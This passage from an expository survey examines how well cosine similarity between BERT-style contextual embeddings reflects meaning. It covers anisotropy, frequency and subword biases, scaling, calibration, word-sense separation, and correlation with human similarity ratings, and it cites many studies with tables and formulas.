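The prediction that corrections won't help also conflicts with earlier results. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, applied several corrections to the smaller BERT's sentence vectors and measured the rank correlation with human ratings (on a scale where 100 is perfect):

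| Treatment | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3 |
| Remove the strongest direction | 51.8 |
| Standardise each coordinate | 55.5 |
| Remove the ten strongest directions | 60.4 |
| Standardise, then remove six directions | 63.5 |
| BERT-flow | 65.6 |

BERT-flow is a reversible function, trained without any ratings, that maps the vectors to an even, bell-shaped distribution. All five treatments helped, but each changes the spread of the vectors as well as their average, so none isolates the effect of removing a shift shared by all the vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel came closer to isolating it, finding that subtracting the mean was usually enough to improve agreement with ratings of words.

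Cosine similarity also works less well when variance is spread unevenly across a model's coordinates. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 models and seven datasets. In ten models, no single coordinate held more than 1 per cent of the variance, and the best alternative beat cosine by only 0.001 in rank correlation. In the other nine, the best alternative beat it by 0.055 on average. Comparing coordinates by rank, which limits the influence of extreme values, gave nearly all of that gain. The share of variance in the largest coordinate correlated at 0.95 with the gain.

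When Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine recovered most of its lost performance and the alternatives lost nearly all their advantage over it. Parupudi acknowledges that this also removes anything else those directions contain. Still, a few high-variance directions can clearly harm cosine's performance, whether or not they are related to frequency or punctuation.

### Frequent words look too dissimilar

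*Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) describes how words of similar frequency end up closer together in static embeddings than their meanings warrant. In BERT, a word's frequency also affects how far apart the embeddings of its occurrences are.

In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) estimated how often each word occurred in BERT's training text. They then took about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, each labelled by experts for whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "avoid" has the same meaning in "I try to avoid the company of gamblers" and "We avoided the ball", but "carry" has different meanings in a sentence about carrying camping gear and one about sound that carries over water.

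The more frequent the word, the lower the cosine between its two occurrences. This was true within both the same-meaning pairs and the different-meaning pairs, where frequency explained 13 and 14 per cent of the variation respectively. It remained true when the researchers controlled for the word's number of dictionary senses, its part of speech and whether its form was identical in both sentences.

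They also used cosine to predict the labels, counting any pair above 0.8 as having the same meaning. Among the most frequent tenth of the examples, people had labelled 54 per cent as having the same meaning, but only 25 per cent had a cosine above 0.8. In a second dataset, which includes pairs of different words, frequent words again had lower cosines than their human ratings would suggest.

The likely reason is that frequent words have more widely scattered vectors. For each of 39,621 words, Zhou and colleagues took ten occurrences and found the smallest sphere that contains all ten vectors. The sphere's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. If the sphere has radius r and its centre is at distance d from the origin, the lowest possible cosine between two vectors inside it is:

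lowest cosine = 1 − 2 · (r/d)²

When r/d is 0.2, the lowest cosine between two occurrences of a word is 0.92, so every pair passes a cut-off of 0.8. When r/d is 0.4, the lowest cosine is 0.68, so some pairs fail. A single cut-off is therefore stricter for words with large spheres, unless their centres are also further from the origin.

A wide scatter isn't necessarily an error, since common words appear in more varied contexts and may have finer shades of meaning than a dictionary lists. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) partly addresses this objection by putting country names into identical sentences, such as one about visiting a country and trying its food. The spheres for African, Oceanian, Central American and Caribbean countries were still 10 to 15 per cent smaller than those for North American ones. There is no obvious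 reason why such a sentence would change the meaning of "Canada" more than that of "Kenya".

Country names also differed in how many other countries they resembled. On average, a North American country had a cosine of at least 0.7 with 5 other countries, and a South American country with 31. Multilingual BERT, trained on Wikipedia in 104 more languages, showed much the same pattern. People might also find some of these countries more alike than others, but the study has no human ratings of countries for comparison.

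A further experiment suggests that BERT mixes more context into the vectors of frequent words. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 30 sentences a mask marker's vector came from, then tested it on the vectors of other words in the same sentences. It misidentified the sentence 4.5 per cent of the time for words that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in BERT's training text, but less than 0.07 per cent of the time for words that occurred over 100,000 times.

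Frequency is not easy to correct for. In the 2022 study, adding it to a linear model that predicts human ratings from cosine raised the share of variation explained only from 44.3 to 44.6 per cent. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022), a survey, describes a later method that discounts the length of a word's vector according to the word's frequency, and reports that this resolves the underestimation.

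### Sparse regions around rare words

Li and colleagues found a different frequency effect in BERT's static word vectors:

| Frequency rank | Average vector length | Average distance to the three nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 100 to 500 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| 500 to 5,000 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| Beyond 5,000 | 1.45 | 1.30 |

Frequent words lie close together near the origin, while rare words lie far from both the origin and their neighbours. Li and colleagues suggest that this leaves holes around the rare words, where a vector has no clear meaning. A sentence vector made by averaging word vectors could fall in one of these holes.

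This is weak evidence about contextual vectors. Li and colleagues argue that words and contexts share one space, because BERT predicts a word from the dot product of a context vector and a word vector. But Zhou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the sphere's radius with the average length of a word's contextual vectors, so frequent words tend to have longer contextual vectors, not shorter ones. Also, much of the increase in distance in the table comes from the increase in length, which doesn't affect cosine similarity. From the first row to the last, distance increases by 69 per cent and length by 53 per cent.

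Changing how a model learns can reduce frequency effects and anisotropy together. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) reports an experiment with a small RoBERTa in which half of each training signal went to words with grammatical roles similar to the correct word's. Rare words therefore benefited from examples of common ones. The researchers measured frequency bias as how much more accurate the model was on grammar questions when the correct answer contained the more common words. This bias fell from 9.8 points to −0.2, while the average cosine fell from 0.51 to 0.34. The result fits the idea that frequency contributes to anisotropy, but the training change could have caused both drops independently. The grammar questions also tested the model's predictions, not the distances between words.

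### Words in several pieces

Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) note in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* that these models learn the distribution of subwords, not of words. BERT receives "tomfoolery" as "tom", "##fo", "##ole" and "##ry", none of which is closely related in meaning to the whole word. A researcher who wants one vector for the word has to combine the vectors of the four subwords, usually by averaging them.

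Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, tested how well this works. They averaged each word's vectors over ten sentences and compared the cosines with similarity scores from WordNet, a database that arranges word senses in a hierarchy. Since BERT mostly splits rare words, they also made a smaller dataset in which all the words had similar frequencies. These are BERT's rank correlations on that dataset:

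| Kind of word | Neither word split | One word split | Both words split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns with one sense | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Verbs with one sense | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Nouns with several senses | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Verbs with several senses | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Splitting made the match worse except for nouns with several senses. In BERT, the drop was statistically significant only for nouns with one sense, the largest group. WordNet's scores are only a rough guide to human judgement, especially for verbs.

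Where BERT splits a word can matter too. It cuts "saltshaker" into "salts", "##hak" and "##er", breaking up the root "shake". For pairs of split verbs with several senses, the correlation was 0.48 when the roots were intact and 0.32 when they weren't. But for nouns with one sense, the pairs with broken roots had a slightly higher correlation.

Two split words also had higher cosines on average than two whole words. This appears to contradict Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno, who found no subword bias in BERT, but they compared individual fragments and Garí Soler and colleagues compared averages. Averaging can raise cosines by itself. Averages of k unrelated vectors have the same centre, at distance m from the origin, but their squared spread around it falls from s² to s²/k, so the typical cosine becomes:

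m² / (m² + s²/k)

If m and s are equal, the cosine between two random vectors is about 0.5. If each vector is instead the average of two random vectors, the cosine rises to about 0.67. The pieces of one word are related, so the real increase should be smaller. The same arithmetic makes long texts look more alike than short ones. The typical cosine between two averages of twenty unrelated vectors is 0.95.

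BERT's sentence similarities also follow spelling and wording too closely. Li and colleagues measured edit distance, the number of edits needed to turn one sentence into another. Its rank correlation with BERT's similarity was −0.50, but its correlation with human ratings was only −0.25. A small edit can reverse a sentence's meaning, as in "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant." BERT-flow weakened the correlation between edit distance and similarity to −0.28, close to the human figure. Edit distance tends to grow with sentence length, so part of the correlation may come from length.

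### Cosine depends on the scale of the coordinates

Even without these biases, a model's training may not determine what its cosines are. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed this for linear models that recommend items to users. Such a model gives each user and each item a vector and predicts the user's interest from the dot product. Multiplying one coordinate by 3 in every item vector and dividing it by 3 in every user vector leaves all the predictions unchanged:

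| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| User | (6, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Item 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Item 2 | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| User · item 1 | 8 | 8 |
| User · item 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Cosine of the two items | 0 | 0.8 |

The two items score as either unrelated or very similar depending on the scaling, which doesn't affect the model's predictions. Steck and colleagues found an extreme case in which every item has a cosine of 0 with every other item.

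This freedom depends on the penalty that training uses to keep the numbers small. If the penalty applies to the product of the user and item matrices, any scaling is equally good. If it applies to each matrix separately, only one scaling is optimal and the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues point out that even unique cosines are not necessarily good measures of similarity. They expect deep models to have similar or worse problems, but they analysed only linear ones.

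The argument does apply to BERT's last layer. The parts of the model that make predictions multiply that layer's normalised output by further learned weights. Doubling one coordinate's gain and bias in the normalisation, and halving the later weights that multiply that coordinate, would change the cosines without changing any predictions. In the lower layers, the residual connections and later normalisations prevent such a simple rescaling.

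BERT's cosines are reproducible, since everyone who downloads the same model gets the same gains, and they agree with human ratings to some extent. But success at predicting words is no evidence that the coordinates have the right relative scale for measuring similarity. Standardising the vectors cancels any rescaling of a coordinate, though the training task doesn't justify the resulting equal weights either.

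### Calibrating or replacing cosine

The same cosine can correspond to very different human ratings in different models, although researchers often use a fixed value, such as 0.8, as the threshold for calling two texts similar. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six current sentence models on pairs that people had rated, with the ratings rescaled to a range of 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.8 corresponded to an average rating of 0.763 in one model and 0.189 in another. All six models ranked the pairs in roughly the same order as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86, but 17.5 per cent of the pairs reached 0.8 in one model and 84.5 per cent in another.

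For each model, Tacheny corrects the cosines by fitting an increasing function that converts them into human ratings. Among pairs scoring above 0.8, the share that people rated as truly similar was 29 to 73 per cent before calibration, depending on the model, and 79 to 86 per cent after.

The calibrated values didn't transfer well to two other datasets, where people had rated how related the sentences were. One model's average error on the first dataset rose from 0.041 before calibration to about 0.11 after. The six models were still comparable with one another because their errors were in the same direction.

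Calibrating cosine with an increasing function can't remove the confounds, because such a function never reverses the order of two pairs. If cosine ranks a pair of frequent words too low, the calibrated score does too. Correcting that would require a function that also takes frequency into account.

In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Ai (2026) proposes replacing cosine with a measure called recos. It divides the dot product of two vectors by the largest dot product that reordering their coordinates could produce, or by the most negative one if the original dot product is negative. Two vectors get a score of 1 whenever their coordinates have the same rank order, even if the values aren't proportional. Recos correlated better with human ratings than cosine did in 71 of 77 combinations of model and dataset, but the average correlation rose only from 65.83 to 66.12, and the correlation for BERT from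 75.52 to 75.65.

Recos doesn't solve the problem of a dominant coordinate. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine and a recos of 0.99, because the tens dominate both the dot product and the number it is divided by. Their rank correlation is only 0.5. This may partly explain why Parupudi found much larger gains from comparing ranks alone, at least in models with a few dominant coordinates.

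## Whether the vectors separate word senses

A word's vector should change when its meaning changes. The easy case is homonymy, where a word has unrelated meanings, as "bank" does when it refers to a riverbank or a financial institution. In polysemy, the senses are related. Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, give the example of "bottle", which can mean a container or the liquid inside it. "Box" and "glass" alternate in the same way, so this kind of polysemy is regular, and speakers can extend the pattern to new words. "Book" follows another regular pattern, since it can mean a physical object or the text it contains. Some shifts in meaning are too fine for any dictionary to list, such as the difference between "dog" in a sentence about police work and in one about a lapdog.

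Psychologists disagree about how people store the different meanings of a word. On the discrete view, the mind has something like dictionary entries. *Are lexical representations graded or discrete?* describes the usual version, in which the two unrelated meanings of "bat" have separate entries, while "paper" has a single entry that covers both printer paper and a term paper. *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous* (Trott and Bergen, 2023) contrasts this with a continuous view, in which there are no entries and each context leads to its own point in a continuous space of meanings.

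If the discrete view is right and BERT's vectors reflect meaning, the vectors for "bank" should form separate clusters, and a vector's position within its cluster should be unrelated to meaning. If the continuous view is right, distances between vectors should reflect differences in meaning at every scale, and uses with intermediate meanings should fall between the others. Clusters for homonyms are weak evidence for discrete senses, because a continuous space can have them too when people seldom talk about anything halfway between, say, a riverbank and a lender. Polysemous words and variation within a single sense are more informative.

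### How much a word's vectors vary

Ethayarajh measured the variation in two ways. Self-similarity is the average cosine between a word's occurrences:

self-similarity = average of cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of occurrences i ≠ j

A word's self-similarity is the average cosine between its vectors in different contexts, and it is 1 for a static embedding. After subtracting the average cosine between random words, Ethayarajh found that self-similarity fell towards the upper layers of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer. Stopwords had some of the lowest values in every layer. In ELMo, the words with the lowest values were "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to".

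Maximum explainable variance (MEV) is the share of the variation that lies along the single best direction. Stack a word's vectors into a matrix with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. Then:

MEV = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

A value of 1 means that one static vector, rescaled as needed, could replace all the contextual ones. After Ethayarajh again subtracted the figure for random words, the average was below 5 per cent in every layer of all three models.

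Ethayarajh concluded that the models do not assign each word one of a finite number of sense vectors. If they did, a single direction would explain more of the variance in a word's vectors, and the vectors of stopwords, which Ethayarajh takes to have few senses, would vary less across contexts.

### Does the variation rule out senses?

The 5 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with its own formula. For n vectors of equal length whose average cosine is c, the formula implies:

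MEV ≥ c + (1 − c)/n

A word whose occurrences have an average cosine of 0.5 must therefore have an MEV above 50 per cent before any adjustment. In ELMo's input layer, where a word has the same vector in every context, the MEV is exactly 100 per cent. But Ethayarajh reports average unadjusted MEVs below 5 per cent for all layers of ELMo and BERT.

The calculation may have subtracted a mean that the formula does not include. For example, the best direction for the two vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) is (1, 0), which accounts for 200 of their 202 units of squared length, or 99 per cent. But both vectors have the value 10 along that direction, so the variance along it is zero. A program that found the direction first and then measured the variance around the mean would report 0 instead of 99 per cent. Whether or not this happened, the published figure is not a reliable measure of how well one vector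 could replace many.

Even a correct figure of 5 per cent would be compatible with discrete senses. Suppose a word has two equally common senses whose centres are 10 units apart in BERT's 768 dimensions, and its occurrences scatter around each centre with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. The share of the variance along the line between the centres is:

(25 + 1) / (25 + 768) = 3.3 per cent

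A boundary halfway between the centres would still put fewer than one occurrence in a million on the wrong side. The scatter is small in each dimension but adds up over all 768.

The argument from stopwords has its own problems. Stopwords such as "of" and "to" can have several senses. *BERT Has Uncommon Sense* (2021) cites an effort by Nathan Schneider and colleagues to label the senses of English prepositions and possessives, a category that includes three of ELMo's five most variable words. Stopwords are also the most frequent words in the language, and Zhou and colleagues found that frequent words had lower cosine similarity between their occurrences, even after controlling for the number of dictionary senses.

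Self-similarity is also sensitive to a few coordinates. In layer 11 of BERT, one coordinate accounts for most of the average cosine, so a word's self-similarity depends heavily on how much that coordinate varies across the word's contexts. Subtracting the average cosine between random words doesn't remove this dependence, and it limits the adjusted score. If that average is 0.99, the adjusted self-similarity cannot exceed 0.01, even for a word whose vector never changes. Ethayarajh describes GPT-2's last layer as almost maximally context-specific, but the subtraction would produce a value near zero there even if the vectors didn't change with context.

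If the high baseline comes from a component that all the vectors share, a better correction is:

(self-similarity − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

With a self-similarity of 0.998 and a baseline of 0.99, subtraction gives 0.008 and this formula gives 0.8.

Two occurrences of a word in the same sense usually have different BERT vectors. This rules out only the simplest discrete model, in which each sense has one fixed vector. The vectors could still cluster around a limited number of senses, and testing this requires labelled senses.

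### Finding a sense by distance

The simplest such test gives an occurrence the sense of its nearest labelled neighbour. Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, did this with cosine distance, joining the last four layers of the larger BERT. For comparison they used ELMo and Flair, a model that reads text character by character. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. For the two SemEval tests, they are the better result from two sets of labelled examples:

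| Test | Always the most common sense | Flair | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SensEval-2 | 54.8 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 76.1 |
| SensEval-3 | 59.0 | 68.8 | 70.7 | 78.6 |
| SemEval 2007, broad senses | 70.9 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 81.1 |
| SemEval 2007, fine senses | 48.4 | 51.0 | 52.6 | 59.8 |

BERT beat the baseline of always choosing a word's most common sense by about 20 points on the SensEval tests and by 10 or 11 on the SemEval tests. The SensEval tests had more labelled examples, averaging 11 and 33 per sense, against 5 to 7 for SemEval. With fewer examples, the nearest one is more likely to be close for some reason other than sense. In one error, the nearest neighbour of "grass bank", in a sentence about a marine throwing a grenade, was "river bank" in a sentence about guns. The military setting evidently mattered more than the kind of bank. However, WordNet defines the two senses as "a long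 ridge or pile" and "sloping land", a difference few readers would care about.

Comparing vectors by distance also misses some of the information they contain about word sense. On the SemEval tests, a 2019 system that trained a neural network on BERT's vectors scored 90.6 and 71.4. Unlike cosine, the network could learn which features of a vector matter for sense.

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, compared each occurrence of a word with the average vector for each of its senses, instead of with single examples. They calculated the averages from SemCor, a corpus in which people have labelled words with WordNet senses. The smaller BERT scored 71.1 and ELMo 70.1, both modest improvements on the 64.8 achieved by always choosing the most common sense.

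They also suggested that sense has its own subspace within BERT's vectors. A trained projection from 768 dimensions down to 128 kept accuracy at 71.2 per cent. But random projections tend to preserve distances fairly well, and a random projection to 128 dimensions reached 69.6 per cent, so most of the trained projection's accuracy can be explained without a special subspace. The gap was wider at 32 dimensions, with 68.0 per cent for the trained projection and 64.6 for the random one, which is better evidence that some directions matter more for sense than others.

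A neighbouring sentence can also move a word's vector towards the wrong sense. Coenen and colleagues took 25,096 pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". They checked whether each occurrence of the word was closer to the average vector for its own sense or to the average for the other. The share closer to the wrong average rose from 2.43 per cent in separate sentences to 8.23 per cent in joined ones. Because "and" makes each pair a single sentence, a difference in segment vectors can't explain the rise. This supports the idea that attention between sentences caused at least part of the drop that Mickus and colleagues found when two sentences shared an input.

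Coenen and colleagues concluded that words indiscriminately absorb meaning from all their neighbours, but their control suggests a narrower effect. Adding a random sentence did not change how close a word was to its own sense relative to the other sense, so the shift seems to depend on the same word appearing in its other sense. The error rates are lower than they would be in practice, because the test offered only two senses and the averages apparently included the test occurrences.

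### Words with more senses vary more

If BERT's vectors reflect senses, words with many senses should have lower self-similarity than words with one. Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021) tested this in *Let's Play Mono-Poly* with 418 English words that have one sense and 418 that have several. They drew sentences from SemCor in sets of ten. For "room", for example, one set used only the chamber sense, another was a random sample, and a third covered as many senses as possible.

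In every layer of BERT, self-similarity was highest for words with one sense. For words with several senses, it was highest when all ten sentences used the same sense, lower for the random sample and lowest for the balanced one. These three sets contain the same words, so frequency can't explain the differences between them. This is the best evidence that the spread of a word's vectors depends partly on sense, not just on how varied its contexts are, although different senses also occur in different contexts.

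More surprisingly, "room" varies more than a word like "hotel" even when all ten sentences use the same sense. On a strictly discrete view, one sense of "room" should vary no more than the only sense of "hotel". Garí Soler and Apidianaki take the difference as a sign that BERT has learned in training which words are polysemous. Frequency could also explain it, because the words with several senses were much more common, and the same-sense comparison did not control for this. The researchers did balance frequency in a comparison that used the random samples, and words with more senses still had lower self-similarity.

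Word frequency alone is a strong predictor of polysemy. A classifier that used only frequency distinguished words with one sense from words with several with 77 per cent accuracy, compared with 79 per cent for one that used BERT's cosines. With four levels of polysemy, accuracy was 41 per cent using frequency and 49 per cent using BERT's self-similarity, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

Some words divide into senses more cleanly than others. The stone and music senses of "rock" are easy to tell apart, but the object and text senses of "book" are harder to separate. Garí Soler and Apidianaki studied 56 words, each with ten uses that people had rated for similarity. They clustered each word's BERT vectors and computed a silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with how well the raters agreed with one another about the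 word, compared with 0.80 for clusters built from the human ratings. The 0.69 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best of BERT's twelve layers using the same 56 words. But the vectors seem to form more distinct clusters for words whose senses people find easier to tell apart, which would not be expected if every word had a fixed list of equally distinct senses.

### Human ratings of homonyms and polysemes

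Nair and colleagues tested whether the distances between a word's senses in BERT match people's judgments of how related those senses are. Across 32 words, they asked 105 students to arrange cards on a screen, placing related senses of a word close together. Each card showed one WordNet sense with a definition and an example. The researchers then averaged BERT's vectors for each sense and compared the distances between these averages with the distances between the cards. The rank correlation was 0.565, compared with 0.062 for randomly placed cards.

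The correlation was 0.623 for verbs, 0.487 for nouns, and 0.345 for words whose uses were spread more evenly over many senses. Because Nair and colleagues rescaled the distances to give every word the same maximum, the correlation doesn't show whether BERT puts the senses of "bank" further apart than those of "bottle".

In a separate comparison, BERT's vectors for unrelated (homonymous) senses, such as bat the animal and bat the sports equipment, were reliably further apart than those for related (polysemous) senses, such as chicken the animal and chicken the meat. A classifier trained on the vectors had an F1 of 0.992 for homonymous pairs and 0.752 for polysemous pairs. The researchers decided for themselves which pairs were homonymous, and with only 32 words there can't have been many such pairs.

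The lower score for polysemy isn't necessarily a defect, because overlapping senses should have overlapping vectors, which a classifier will confuse. The classifier's rate of confusion between two senses predicted the human placements better than cosine did (0.649 against 0.518 on the same words). Part of that advantage comes from the classifier's training on labelled senses.

A better test is whether the model ranks the distances between related senses correctly. *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context* (2021) reports that the best Transformer models identify homonyms adequately, but cites earlier work by Janosch Haber and Massimo Poesio in which contextual models failed to predict how similar a polysemous word's senses are. *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021) extends that work with new human ratings. People rated some senses of a word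 as much more similar than others, and the ratings gave tentative evidence that words with the same type of polysemy follow the same pattern. If that holds up, a semantic space should have the right distances between the senses of "bottle" and similar distances for "box" and "glass".

Natural sentences differ in many ways besides the sense of one word. *RAW-C* (2021), a dataset by Trott and Bergen, keeps these other differences small. As *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) explains, each word appears in four short sentences, two for each of two senses, and a single modifier or closing phrase determines the sense, as in "marinated lamb". People rated the 672 resulting pairs from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (same sense). Trott and Bergen found that cosine distances from BERT and ELMo correlated with these ratings. But the distances underestimated how similar people judged uses of the same sense to be and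 overestimated the similarity of unrelated senses, so the vectors separated senses less sharply than people did.

Trott and Bergen (2023) used language models to compare theories of how people represent word meaning. In two behavioural experiments, they tested whether a change of sense had an effect beyond what distance in a continuous space predicts. The results favoured a hybrid theory, in which words have distinct senses located in a continuous space. If people represent words this way, cosine distance alone misses the boundaries between senses, even where it captures the gradations in meaning correctly.

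### Same word or same meaning?

All of these tests compare uses of the same word. A semantic space should also place different words with the same meaning closer together than two unrelated meanings of one word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, found the reverse inside nine models, from the smaller BERT to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

Ait Hou and Hwa studied neurons, the individual numbers inside a model's feed-forward networks. When a neuron responds to both lenders and riversides, researchers often infer that the model has stored two unrelated concepts in it to save space. Ait Hou and Hwa suspected that many such neurons respond to the word "bank" itself. They selected 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses and compared four kinds of sentence pairs, with the same or a different word and the same or a different meaning. In every model,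 the same word with a different meaning produced more similar activity (an average cosine of 0.117 in the largest model) than a different word with the same meaning (0.076).

To measure the effect of the word itself, they divided this difference by the full range:

(same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

A value above zero means that word identity affects the vectors more than meaning does. In BERT, the value fell from 0.66 in the first layer to 0.21 in the last, so the upper layers reduce the imbalance but don't reverse it. Most of the other models use only the words before the target, which should make word identity look more important than it would with the full sentence.

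Ait Hou and Hwa also found that word identity is concentrated in a few dimensions. Removing 20 of them from GPT-2 and from the one-billion-parameter Pythia cut the gap by 37 to 51 per cent, and removing 50 reversed it. The dimensions came from the differences between 62 words and their synonyms, and 50 dimensions can contain nearly all of those differences, so some reversal was to be expected unless the researchers tested other words.

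These measurements concern activity inside the layers, but *CALE* (Liétard and Loiseau, 2025) found the same ordering in the vectors that researchers usually compare, using XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT. Before additional training, the average cosine distance was 0.130 between two meanings of one word and 0.157 between different words with the same meaning. For example, "recognize" can mean to discern shapes or to acknowledge a state, and "distinguish" shares only the first meaning. This ordering violates the requirement that similar meanings should have similar vectors.

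### Training a space for senses

CALE (Concept-Aligned Embeddings) corrects the ordering by further training. Liétard and Loiseau made about 156,000 training pairs from SemCor and labelled each pair by whether its two words express the same WordNet concept. Training pulls same-concept pairs together and pushes other pairs at least a set distance apart. Tags mark the word in each sentence that the model should represent.

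After training, the average distance between two meanings of one word was 0.343, and between different words with the same meaning it was 0.269. The researchers also tested whether a single cut-off distance could separate same-concept pairs from the rest, using words and concepts that were not in the training data:

| Pairs | XLM-R, middle layers | CALE, from XLM-R | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same word | 59.1 | 65.9 | 50 |
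| Different words | 68.4 | 86.4 | 50 |

Most of the gain came from pairs of different words. Telling apart the senses of a single word remained difficult, and the best CALE model reached only 67.2 per cent. This is partly because WordNet's sense distinctions are very fine, and related senses should have similar vectors. Silhouette scores with WordNet concepts as the clusters also stayed below 0.1 for every model, so even a space trained on these concepts doesn't divide neatly into them.

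Training objectives can make a large difference to sense separation in other models too. Sui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, trained image-and-text models from scratch and tested six ambiguous words from photo captions, including "pitcher", "trunk" and "mouse". For each occurrence, they checked whether the nearest other occurrence of the word had the same sense. They also checked how often the nearest occurrence of a different word came from the same area of life, as when "pitcher" in a baseball caption lies next to "plate" in another:

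| Training | Same sense (%) | Same area of life (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching captions to images | 97.9 | 43.2 |
| Generating captions and images | 73.9 | 9.5 |
| Both | 98.8 | 23.2 |
| Chance | 47.2 | 11.1 |

The high scores for separating senses are weaker evidence than they seem, because Sui and colleagues identified the senses by cue words in the captions. They labelled a "trunk" as an elephant's if the caption mentioned an elephant, so a vector that merely reflected the presence of the word "elephant" would score well. Comparing the models is more useful. The model trained on both tasks separated senses slightly better than the one trained only on matching, but it was far worse at grouping different words from the same area of life.

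## Agreement with human judgements of similarity

One way to test a semantic space against evidence from outside it is to ask people how similar pairs of words are. Researchers collect ratings for a set of pairs, compute the cosine for each pair, and correlate the two lists. They usually report Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs. For n pairs without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n · (n² − 1))

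The result depends on what the raters judged. "Cup" and "mug" are similar, whereas "cup" and "coffee" are related: they go together, but a cup is nothing like coffee. An invented example shows how much this matters:

| Pair | Rank by similarity | Rank by relatedness | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup, mug | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| cat, lion | 2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| apple, candy | 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| cup, coffee | 4 | 2 | 0.7 |

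These cosines have a rank correlation of 0.4 with similarity and 1 with relatedness. Researchers therefore use separate benchmarks for the two. *SimLex-999* (2014) introduced 999 word pairs rated for similarity, and SimVerb-3500 has 3,500 pairs of verbs. MEN has 3,000 pairs rated for relatedness. The older WordSim-353 mixes the two, so researchers later split it into similarity and relatedness subsets.

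### Averaging occurrences

Human raters judge words without sentences, but BERT's vector for a word depends on the sentence it appears in. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, therefore collected Wikipedia sentences containing each word and averaged the word's vectors across them. The averaged vectors agreed with human ratings much better than vectors from giving BERT the word on its own, and better than vectors made from the highest or lowest value of each coordinate.

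They tested 2,005 words, so 10,000 contexts in total means about five per word and a million means about 500, with more for common words. The rank correlations below use the best layer for each benchmark (RG65 is a set of 65 noun pairs from 1965):

| Vectors | Contexts | RG65 | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | – | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.442 | 0.364 |
| GloVe | – | 0.687 | 0.607 | 0.371 | 0.227 |
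| Smaller BERT | 10,000 | 0.517 | 0.683 | 0.457 | 0.304 |
| Smaller BERT | 1,000,000 | 0.724 | 0.705 | 0.513 | 0.395 |
| Larger BERT | 1,000,000 | 0.777 | 0.730 | 0.524 | 0.428 |
| Smaller GPT-2 | 100,000 | 0.516 | 0.640 | 0.455 | 0.313 |

With five contexts per word, the smaller BERT beat word2vec only on SimLex-999. With 500, it beat word2vec on all four benchmarks, although word2vec was trained on about thirty times as much text. GPT-2 did worse than word2vec on three of the four, so contextual models do not always score well.

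Choosing the best layer for each benchmark favours BERT, because word2vec has only one set of vectors. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also report results for layer 1 alone, with 500,000 contexts. The larger BERT still beat word2vec on every benchmark, but its lead on SimVerb-3500 was small (0.369 to 0.364), and the smaller BERT scored below word2vec there, at 0.355.

The best layer also depends on the number of contexts. With 100,000 contexts, the smaller BERT did best in its first few layers and much worse above them. As the number grew, the best layer moved up, from layer 1 to layer 15 for the larger BERT on SimLex-999. Sampling error explains this well. If a word's vectors typically lie at distance s from their true average, the average of n of them is off by about s/√n, which is 0.45s for five contexts and 0.045s for 500. Vectors in the upper layers are more scattered, so those layers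 need more contexts. The upper layers may also have done worse because the vectors were not standardised, a step that *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) recommends as essential.

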